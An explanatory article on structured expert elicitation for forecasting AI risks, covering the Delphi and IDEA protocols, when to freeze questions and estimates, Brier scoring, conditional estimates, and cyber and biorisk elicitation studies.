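# Structured expert elicitation for AI forecasts: when to revise judgments and when to freeze them

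## What structured expert elicitation is, and what it means to freeze a judgment

Structured expert elicitation is a procedure with set steps for obtaining probabilities or quantities from several experts and combining them. Organisations use it when a decision needs a number and there is too little data to calculate one. Health researchers have used it to estimate how long patients will survive after a new cell therapy, and security researchers to estimate how much an AI system would help a criminal group with malware. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) count an exercise as structured if the organisers prepare a protocol in advance and then use it.

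The people who answer are the panel, and a round is an occasion when they all give or confirm their estimates. The organisers eventually have to set a freeze, the point after which a question, a body of evidence or an estimate may not change in the record. Choosing that point is hard in AI forecasting because AI keeps changing while the panel is still answering.

### Why AI forecasts rest on expert judgment

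Many questions that governments ask about AI concern events with no past cases to count. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available forecasting methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the authors checked it.) They found that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes, so nobody can yet check how well anyone predicts the arrival of human-level AI. The results of models that project from trends in computing power depend heavily on assumptions their builders choose, even though these models look more objective.

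Test scores do not remove the need for judgment either, because a score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems, is not a probability of harm. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers showed cybersecurity experts a task from the benchmark Cybench and asked them to imagine an AI system that could solve that task but none harder. The experts then estimated the probability that a cybercrime group with access to the system would succeed in developing and deploying malware. The researchers repeated the question with increasingly hard tasks to map test performance to risk. Each answer was a conditional estimate, meaning an estimate of one thing that assumes another has happened.

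A one-off survey is cheaper than structured elicitation. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. For the full automation of labour, however, the median date in the 2023 survey was 2116, which is 69 years later, even though many readers would consider the two questions similar. Surveys on this scale show how opinion varies across a field. But respondents who read a question differently have no chance to discover that, and a shift between two surveys can reflect both changes of mind and changes in who answered.

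In a structured exercise, far fewer people each do far more work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert made 50 estimates for a single model of ransomware attacks, covering ten risk factors at five levels of AI performance. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them, and a written reason. The experts then went through a second round.

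Public guesses are at the other end. An executive who says human-level AI is a few years off, for example, usually has not even fixed the question by defining the event, giving a probability, and setting a date on which anyone could call the claim wrong.

### From bombing estimates to AI risk

The method began at RAND, an American think tank that advised the US Air Force. In 1951 Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the anonymous first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after further questionnaires the range was 167 to 360. The study stayed secret for a decade. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) then described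 the technique in a journal.

Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, argued that relying on a single adviser is risky in areas where equally competent people disagree, and that committees tend to follow whoever talks most. The psychological studies he cited had found no significant link between influence in a group and competence in the problem. The Delphi method therefore kept answers anonymous, controlled what feedback passed between experts, and reported a statistic such as the median instead of an agreed view. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used it to make forecasts as far as fifty years ahead, with 82 respondents in six panels answering four questionnaires about two months apart. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

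Nuclear engineers turned to experts because serious reactor accidents are too rare for past records to show how often they happen. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 documented each step of its elicitation for outside review, which exposed how much the experts disagreed. In 1991 Roger Cooke set out a way of weighting experts by their tested performance, which answers part of Sackman's complaint. In 1997 a committee published recommendations on using experts to estimate earthquake hazard. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on estimating risk with language models, describes such elicitation protocols as standard in high-stakes fields and lists AI-assisted cyberattack among the most developed areas of AI risk modelling.

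Four protocols recur in this literature, and Soares and colleagues describe all of them:

- Delphi: experts answer separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between.
- IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate): experts estimate alone, discuss their differences, estimate alone again, and the organisers combine the final answers by formula.
- SHELF (Sheffield elicitation framework): a facilitator collects individual judgments and then leads the group towards one that all can accept.
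- Cooke's classical model: experts also answer test questions with known answers, and their performance on these sets their weight in the result.

The two cybersecurity studies above used IDEA. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also uses it, and states that experts need not reach consensus or even change their first estimates.

### Four things that can be frozen

When an organiser says a forecast is frozen, they may mean that they have fixed the scenario or question, the evidence, the individual estimates, or the rule for combining them. They can fix some of these and leave the others open to revision.

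Gordon and Helmer changed the wording of one question between rounds, which makes it hard to tell why the panel's forecasts moved. They first asked their automation panel about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth. Later they asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. For the last round they added that "comprehend" meant the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. Between the last two rounds the median date moved from 1995 to 1990, and the upper quartile (the date that a quarter of the panel thought too early) moved from 2025 to 2000. The experts may have persuaded one another, or the clearer wording may have removed a misunderstanding. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they could only conjecture about similar items elsewhere in the study.

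The evidence available to experts can change even when the wording of a question doesn't. Sarma and colleagues note that four leading AI laboratories released major new models between November 17 and December 11, 2025. If one expert had filled in a questionnaire at the start of that period and another had filled in the same one at the end, they would have been working from different evidence. An evidence cut-off is the date after which new information is not meant to affect the estimates. In principle, it gives the panel the same evidence to work from, but organisers can't make experts forget what they learned after that date.

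Freezing the individual estimates means that each expert's number stays in the record as given, even if the expert later changes their mind.

The rule for combining experts' estimates deserves more attention than it gets. Suppose five experts put the yearly probability of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.32%, nearly eight times as high. Both are defensible aggregates (single group estimates computed from individual ones), so an organiser who chooses between them after seeing the answers is in effect choosing which probability to report.

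Forecasting platforms can fix a question while leaving the estimates open. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from many users, does this with written rules for resolution, the step of deciding the true answer. Its median date for artificial general intelligence, under the site's own definition, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In re-elicitation, organisers instead ask the same question again in a later exercise and keep the earlier answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

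### Revision and correction

A revision is a change an expert makes to an estimate because their belief has changed. Gordon and Helmer asked their panel on war prevention for the probability of another major war within ten years, once in June 1963 and again in January 1964. The median was 10% both times, but people had joined and left the panel in between, so Gordon and Helmer also examined the answers of those who had replied on both occasions, a group now known as a matched panel. None of them had raised their estimate, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original value (for example, from 10% to 8%).

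A correction fixes an error in the record. The heise online article gives the highest final estimate in the 1951 bombing study as 367 in one paragraph and 360 in another. At least one of those figures is wrong, and correcting it would not change any expert's opinion. Similar errors within an elicitation exercise are a mistyped figure, a misread question, or an incorrect report of what the organisers asked.

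Revisions and corrections of typing errors should be recorded differently. When an expert revises a forecast, both numbers should stay on record because each was the expert's belief at the time. A mistyped number was never the expert's belief, and scoring it would penalise the expert for a typing error. However, an expert whose forecast has just failed has a motive to remember it as mistyped.

### Scoring a probability

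One reason to freeze estimates is to check later how good they were. An expert is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about three in ten of the events they give a 30% chance happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts.

The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

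The squaring gives experts a reason to be honest. Suppose an expert believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*. The score to expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the term (*q* − *p*)² depends on the report, and it is zero when the expert reports exactly what they believe. The rest of the expected score comes from the uncertainty itself, and for an honest forecast of 30% it is 0.21. A score of 0.49 on one question is therefore weak evidence of bad judgment, though an average that high over a hundred questions would be strong evidence.

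Scoring requires a fixed forecast. If an expert gives 30% in January and 95% on the eve of an event that then happens, their score is either 0.49 or 0.0025, depending on which forecast is used. If all the experts on a panel can update at will, comparing their scores partly measures who updated most recently. Scoring also requires an outcome, and a forecast about 2047 will not have one for a long time. This is one reason Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones.

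### Estimates that go stale within months

Researchers can compare and score estimates cleanly only if the estimates are frozen, but frozen estimates can't be revised when new evidence appears. In AI, they can go out of date within months. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 on a yearly cycle, needed two updates before the end of the year because AI capabilities had advanced too quickly for a yearly schedule.

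The clearest case comes from biosecurity. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to the accompanying paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. Tests then showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

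Some of these frozen estimates stayed more useful than others. The forecast of timing was wrong. The 0.3% came from people who mostly thought the capability was years away, so anyone who kept quoting it was relying on an assumption that no longer held. The 1.5% remained more relevant because its condition had come true, though not exactly as written, since the experts had imagined a test in early 2026. If the organisers had let everyone keep adjusting the figures and saved only the latest, the estimates would have stayed current, but they would have lost the evidence that the panel had underestimated AI.

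New results sometimes point to slower progress than forecasters expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The models helped less than most had expected. The median forecast was too high even for novices who had only the internet, at 12% success on three core tasks against an actual 7%. The researchers then showed forecasters the results and repeated the survey. Because they had collected the first answers before anyone knew the outcome, they could measure the original error separately from how forecasters responded to the results.

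## Fixing the scenarios and questions before anyone gives a number

Organisers freeze the wording of a question before anything else, because rewording it between rounds can make it unclear why the answers changed, as happened with Gordon and Helmer's automation panel.

A change of wording, such as a later deadline, can make a panel look more worried even though nobody on it has changed their mind. Suppose an expert believes that a type of accident has a 2% chance of happening in any year. The probability that it happens within three years is then 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. If the organisers extend the deadline by two years before the second round, the same belief gives 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

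The same problem is easier to miss when the wording differs between studies. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the event was a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. In their later survey about the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues counted an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3% a year both times, but this doesn't show that opinion stayed the same, because the second event is broader and the two panels were different.

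### What a question has to settle

A usable question can be read only one way, gives a date, and names the source that will settle the answer. "Will AI soon cause a serious cyberattack?" does none of these. A better version might be "By 31 December 2028, will the national cybersecurity agency of a G7 country publish a report attributing more than $1 billion of losses to one attack in which the attackers used an AI system?" The organisers would still have to define "used", for example by saying whether polishing an email with a chatbot counts.

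In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned vague worries into 75 questions of this kind. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people alive, with AI as a proximate cause. One worry was that automated administration might shut people out of ordinary life. In the finished question, this has happened if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or cross one of several similar thresholds.

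These thresholds are arbitrary, and excluding 4% of voters would be alarming too. But without a threshold, each expert would silently choose their own.

Making a question more precise can also move it away from what the organisers care about. At a 2023 workshop, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that drew a public statement of concern from a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Anyone can check whether such a statement exists, but politicians sometimes express concern about small accidents and keep quiet about large ones. The organisers did work in the right order. They wrote four scenarios for 2030, asked specialists what developments would lead to each, and only then wrote the forecasting questions.

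A clear question can still be useless if its answer wouldn't change anyone's mind. McCaslin and colleagues scored questions by how much a forecaster could expect the answer to change their estimate of extinction risk. A question scores low if it asks about an event that would change the estimate greatly but almost certainly won't happen. Eight superforecasters rated the study's new questions alongside popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. These scores depend on forecasters correctly predicting how the answers would change their estimates, which nobody can check until the questions resolve.

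A pilot is the easiest way to discover that a question can be read in two ways. A few people who will not join the panel answer the draft question and explain in their own words what they think it means. If their explanations differ, the organisers rewrite the question. A pilot can also show whether the task is manageable. The Cybench study of malware risk, for example, tried out one benchmark and one risk factor before later work in the same line of research asked each expert for 50 estimates.

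### What may change after the first round

Once the panel has given its first estimates, organisers may explain what they meant by an ambiguous term, but they may not move a threshold or a date, because the experts would then be answering a different question.

Clarifying a question can change it for some experts. If half the panel thought "AI-assisted" included spellchecking and the organisers rule that out, the question has changed for those experts. The organisers should send the clarified wording to everyone and ask each expert to confirm or replace their estimate. The record should show which wording each expert was answering and note whether they had read the earlier version differently. Replacing a number only because of a misreading is a correction. If an expert does not reply, their old answer stays in the record under the old wording and does not count towards the new aggregate.

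When a threshold has to change, for instance because nobody can measure the event as defined, the organisers should close the old question and start a new one with its own first round.

Laboratory trials face a similar problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial whose results Parry and colleagues' forecasters had tried to predict. After the laboratory work was over, the researchers cut the pass mark for one of the three core tasks to a fifth of its original level, citing limits on the materials they had supplied. They declared the change in the paper and made it before learning which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one group. Any forecaster who had the original mark in mind was predicting success at a harder task, which even fewer novices would have passed,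 so the change can't explain the forecasters' overestimates.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published two papers in December 2025 that show how much work comes before the first estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it.

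The researchers described each possible cyberattack by who attacks, whom they attack and how. Combining the categories gave 560 scenarios. They dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and merged near-duplicates. They favoured attacks that had been common, and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list over several rounds. Nine scenarios remained, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each of two pairs, the scenarios differed mainly in the size of the victim, so that the researchers could look for signs that AI lets the same attackers take on larger targets.

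These filters limit what the results can show. The study estimates that the AI systems of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. But the researchers picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so this result is weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole. The preference for familiar attacks also leaves out new kinds, such as an AI agent attacking on its own account. The researchers defend this for a forecast covering the next 12 months, when they expect new kinds of attack to be a small part of the total, but that defence gets weaker the longer the list stays frozen.

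Each scenario then became a product of four quantities:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers split the probability of success into the steps of an attack. Smaller questions are easier to answer, but each expert may imagine a different attack when answering them, and the combined estimates may not match any attack that could happen. Errors also multiply. If an expert's estimates of the four quantities are each 50% too high, the expected damage comes out at about five times the correct value (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

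### The evidence dossier and the no-AI baseline

Before asking what AI would change, the SaferAI team estimated every quantity for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. They defined this as a world where AI could not solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. Their evidence came from incident reports, case studies, law enforcement, government agencies and security companies. Much of it was two or three years old, which was useful because it predated attackers' widespread adoption of AI.

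The evidence still had gaps. Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations. Sources gave widely different values for what was supposedly the same statistic.

One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline in full, and the team usually accepted the reviewers' suggested changes. The researchers also tested one reviewer by sending him twelve probabilities, after secretly replacing three of them and their written reasons with false ones. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three planted errors. A reviewer who catches false figures may still accept ordinary ones too readily because they are already on the page. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lists this kind of anchoring among its limitations and suggests having several experts build their own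 baselines, which would cost more.

Every expert on the panel then received the background material in an evidence dossier, which included past rates, incident reports and similar historical cases. Organisers should freeze the dossier together with the question wording and give it a version number and an evidence cut-off date. If they have to add something later, they should send it to every expert and record when they sent it.

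Experts may not use the dossier they are given. One member of the SaferAI panel gave an estimate for a world with AI that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. A written reason beside each number helps organisers spot such cases while the expert can still explain them.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on ransomware attacks on small businesses, one of nine scenarios; the other eight had no human panel. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the online discussion between the two rounds. To save effort, the researchers didn't ask about steps that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time without AI, since AI could add little there. Even so, one scenario could take up to a month of part-time work from people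 with a rare mix of skills.

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as they imagined more capable AI. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as they might if they took the disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.8 for one expert, 0.08 for another, and 0.38 on average. A wide range may therefore mean different things from different experts. The correlations don't show who was right, since the whole group could have been wrong.

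For the remaining scenarios, the researchers asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They used one round because a second had not noticeably changed the quality of the estimates. They could compare the simulated experts with humans only on the ransomware scenario. There, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but the simulated quantities were up to 70% lower. When the researchers multiplied all the estimates together, the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large with the human panel's estimates as with the simulated panel's.

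The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this does not show that their answer is right. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers that many language models and 1,321 AI researchers gave to the same question. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers. Answers from five personas built on a single model are likely to vary even less.

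In some cases the simulated panel gave a lower risk for an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though the researchers had specified that the system could also solve all the easier ones. It also estimated that current AI reduced the total risk in two scenarios. The researchers give two reasons for this. The simulated experts lowered several factors slightly on the grounds that AI tools might hinder an attacker, and these small reductions multiplied into a large one. They also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

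The second reason can lower the estimated risk even when the best guess goes up. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution with a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are its ends and *m* is its peak. Suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 1 to 21 with a peak at 2, which gives a mean of 5. A simulated expert who expects AI to help attackers moves the peak up to 2.5 but gives a range of only 1 to 4. The mean falls to 2.5, halving the estimated risk, because the expert left out the bad outcomes at the top of the range.

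The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. This is sensible, especially for the eight scenarios where the only human check on the simulated estimates was one expert looking for implausible values.

### A fixed map from test scores to risk

The most useful idea in the SaferAI study is a way to keep a risk estimate current without asking the panel again. Experts estimate each risk factor at about five levels of AI capability, each tied to a benchmark task. For each level, they assume that an AI system solves that task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten, and usually fails at harder ones. The researchers then fill in the values between the levels. When a company releases a new AI system, the researchers can test it, find where it falls among these levels, and look up the estimated risk.

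The experts' judgments stay frozen while the score changes. If the estimated risk rises after a new release, organisers should record the rise as a change of input, with the name of the AI system and the date of the test. It is not a revision or a correction, because no expert has changed their mind and nobody has made an error.

This works only if a score keeps the same meaning. The team rejected most of the two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks it looked at. Some used multiple-choice questions, which are a poor imitation of an attack. Others used a second AI model to grade the answers. Replacing the grader can change the score for the same answers, and then the frozen map no longer applies.

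The team chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. This ranking is imperfect because a task can take a long time because it is tedious rather than hard. AI systems also don't always fail where humans do, so when a system solves a hard task but misses an easier one, the researchers have to approximate its place in the ranking.

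### Asking about risk if a capability arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to consider thirteen possible AI capabilities, each treated as a condition that was either met or not met. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. For each capability, participants imagined that AI had reached it in early 2026 and estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. They also forecast when each capability would arrive, and most of their dates fell between 2030 and 2040.

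The 1.5% estimate was for one of these conditions, AI matching a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts also estimated the risk on the condition that safeguards were in place. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. If AI companies also had protections against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, the median estimate fell to 0.4%.

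The researchers tested OpenAI's o3 on the virology questions only after collecting the forecasts, so the experts' dossier could not have included the result. The test showed how far the experts had underestimated current AI's abilities. Seeing the result first would have given them a better picture of those abilities, and probably a better estimate of the risk. Organisers have to decide whether it matters more to inform the experts or to measure how well they understand current AI.

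*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* takes as its condition that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also enables them to plan an attack. Under this condition, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The condition is more obviously connected to an epidemic than a test score is, but it is much harder to tell when it has been met.

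### Re-weighting a conditional estimate

An overall estimate is an average over the worlds in which the condition holds and those in which it doesn't, weighted by how likely each is. If *E* is the epidemic and *C* is the capability, then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + (1 − P(*C*)) × P(*E* given not *C*).

An expert might think there is a 4% chance that AI will reach the capability in time, and put the yearly risk at 1.5% if it does and 0.25% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate would then be 0.04 × 1.5% + 0.96 × 0.25% = 0.30%.

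The expert then sees early test results and puts the chance of the capability arriving at 60%. Nothing else has changed, so the overall estimate becomes 0.60 × 1.5% + 0.40 × 0.25% = 1.0%. When a full test confirms the capability, that chance becomes 100% and the overall estimate becomes 1.5%. The overall estimate has risen fivefold from its starting value while the two conditional estimates stayed frozen.

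The same formula lets organisers check answers for consistency. P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) can't be larger than P(*E*). An expert who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the condition holds must therefore think the condition has at most a 20% chance of being true, since 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2. If the same expert says elsewhere that the capability is more likely than not, at least one of their answers needs review. The check applies to individuals, because medians of different questions may come from different people and needn't be consistent.

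The re-weighting also assumes that the capability arrives in roughly the way the expert imagined. If it arrives years early, 1.5% could be too low, because other dangerous capabilities may be close too, or too high, because the test may have been easier than anyone thought.

### When the map stops working

Benchmarks eventually become too easy for AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about a fifth of the Cybench tasks, and by October Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve more than half. Once AI systems can solve the hardest task, every later system gets the same risk estimate, however much more capable it is, so the estimate is at best a lower limit on the risk. A system can also solve the hardest task without becoming much more dangerous if its developers trained it on the benchmark's own tasks.

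The link between score and harm can change too. The SaferAI estimates leave out new defences potential victims might adopt and assume attackers can get round the safeguards on AI systems. If defenders improve or safeguards get stronger, the same score should correspond to less risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that cybercrime changes so quickly that people will have to update its models constantly and eventually replace them.

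The laboratory trial provides the best direct evidence on how well a biology score predicts real use. The AI group could use several leading models, including o3, which had matched the virologists on the test. Hong and colleagues found that 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. One possible reason the high test score didn't carry over is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

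The score may still have been relevant, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and participants with AI got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial tested novices using mid-2025 models, so it can't rule out a larger effect for skilled people or later AI systems.

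Experts can also struggle to imagine a condition. In the biorisk study, the median expert gave a higher risk if AI did well on a virology test (1.5%) than if it enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus (1.25%). This is odd because people worry that a good test result predicts that kind of widespread practical ability. An AI system that matches top virologists might help skilled attackers with something worse than influenza, which could justify the higher number. But the experts may instead have imagined the other details of each scenario differently.

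Parry and colleagues gave their forecasters a more concrete condition: a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer AI systems. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the median forecast of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A trial result reflects practical ability more closely than a benchmark score does, but the trial took eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory, so researchers can't repeat it for every new model.

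The 0.3% in that survey is also a rough test of the earlier study. Parry and colleagues' project began in August 2025, months after o3 had met the condition under which the earlier panel's median expert put the risk at 1.5%. If that estimate had carried over, the new panel should have given a figure near 1.5% even before seeing the trial's results, but its median was a fifth of that. The comparison is loose because the panels were different, some of the new forecasters may not have known about o3's score, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Still, the gap is a reason not to replace 0.3% with 1.5% automatically when a capability arrives, since the 1.5% was only one panel's expectation of what would follow from a hypothetical test result.

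## Collecting first estimates, discussing them and revising

The first round can start once the organisers have frozen the questions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) describes each step of IDEA, in which experts estimate, discuss and estimate again. Its developers created the protocol in response to requests from the Australian government for better biosecurity decisions, and later tested it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011.

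In an ecology study, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*) asked 76 people to forecast 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish on one reef, before the monitoring data came in. The exercise took five weeks and needed only email, forms and one conference call.

### The private first estimate

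At an opening meeting, the organisers explain the task and tell the experts not to discuss it with one another until the discussion phase. They may consult anyone else and use any source. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) compares IDEA with SHELF and Cooke's classical model and finds that all three require a private first estimate. Without one, people tend to defer to dominant personalities.

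For a quantity, such as the number of criminal groups using a type of malware, each expert answers four questions:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. Realistically, what is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts give the extremes first so that they consider the evidence for high and low values before settling on a best estimate. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage uselessly wide ranges, such as 0% to 100%. Organisers usually accept only confidence levels between 50% and 100%, because an expert who gives 30% is claiming that the truth probably lies outside their own range, which is rarely what they mean. For the probability of a single event, IDEA leaves out the fourth question because few people can say how confident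 they are in a probability.

Experts also write a short reason for each estimate. All this takes time, and Hemming and colleagues advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. The SaferAI experts each had to give 200 numbers in the first round alone. They worked remotely, which lets people spread the work out, but organisers should still look for signs of fatigue, such as ranges of identical width towards the end of the form.

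Published guidance differs on how much background experts should see at this stage. The practical guide recommends holding it back until the discussion, because experts may stay too close to any figure they have seen. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), written for researchers planning trials in rare diseases, recommends sending experts a full dossier beforehand.

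In SaferAI's pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, the researchers told experts that attackers would succeed in creating malware 25% of the time without AI. The experts estimated 30% to 35% with the AI systems of the time, and nobody can tell how much the 25% baseline lowered their answers. But without it, one expert might have started from 5% and another from 50%, and a disagreement about ordinary cybercrime would have looked like a disagreement about AI. When the question is how much AI changes something, giving everyone the same baseline seems less risky than leaving it out.

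### Putting ranges on the same scale

A range that an expert is 60% sure of can't be compared directly with one that another expert is 95% sure of. The organisers therefore rescale every range to a common confidence level, usually 80% or 90%:

new lowest = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

new highest = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Here *B* is the best estimate, *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest values, *C* is the expert's confidence and *S* is the common level. Suppose an expert gives a best estimate of 10 and a range of 6 to 18, with 60% confidence. To rescale the range to 80%, the organisers multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by 80/60. The best estimate stays at 10, the lowest value becomes 10 − 4 × (80/60), or about 4.7, and the highest becomes 10 + 8 × (80/60), or about 20.7.

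The numbers 4.7 and 20.7 come not from the expert but from an assumption that ranges widen in proportion to confidence, which may not match how the expert thinks. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best estimate, the 80% range would be about 3.9 to 22.2. The formula can also give impossible values. For a best estimate of 2 and a lowest value of 0.5 at 50% confidence, the new lowest value is −0.4, which organisers would have to raise to zero if the estimate were a number of attackers. If the expert in the first example had been 100% confident, rescaling would have narrowed the range to 6.8 to 16.4 and removed values the expert considered plausible.

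For these reasons, experts have to see the rescaled range and be able to change it in the second round, especially if the organisers plan to score them. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues scored participants on their rescaled ranges, arguing that everyone had seen the ranges and knew they could change them. They also report that more elaborate formulas made little difference to the graphs or the discussions.

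Organisers ask experts for a confidence level and then convert it because people are less overconfident when they choose their own level than when they are asked for, say, a 90% range.

When an expert replaces a rescaled range because it never matched their view, the organisers should record the replacement as a correction to their rescaling rather than a change of mind. They should keep the original, rescaled and replacement ranges. Participants in the reef study typically changed their ranges on seven questions but their best estimates on only three. Some of the range changes may have been responses to the rescaling.

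### Feedback and discussion

Before sharing the results, the organisers look for mistakes, such as a lowest value entered as the best estimate or an answer in kilograms when the question asked for tonnes. They check each one with the expert. For each question, they then graph every expert's range under a code name and send the graph to the panel with the experts' written reasons.

A facilitator leads the discussion by picking out answers that differ and asking what could make the true value so high or so low. The aim is to find out whether experts read the question differently, to share evidence and to test arguments. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* focuses the discussion on the estimates where experts differ most, which saves time when there are dozens of estimates.

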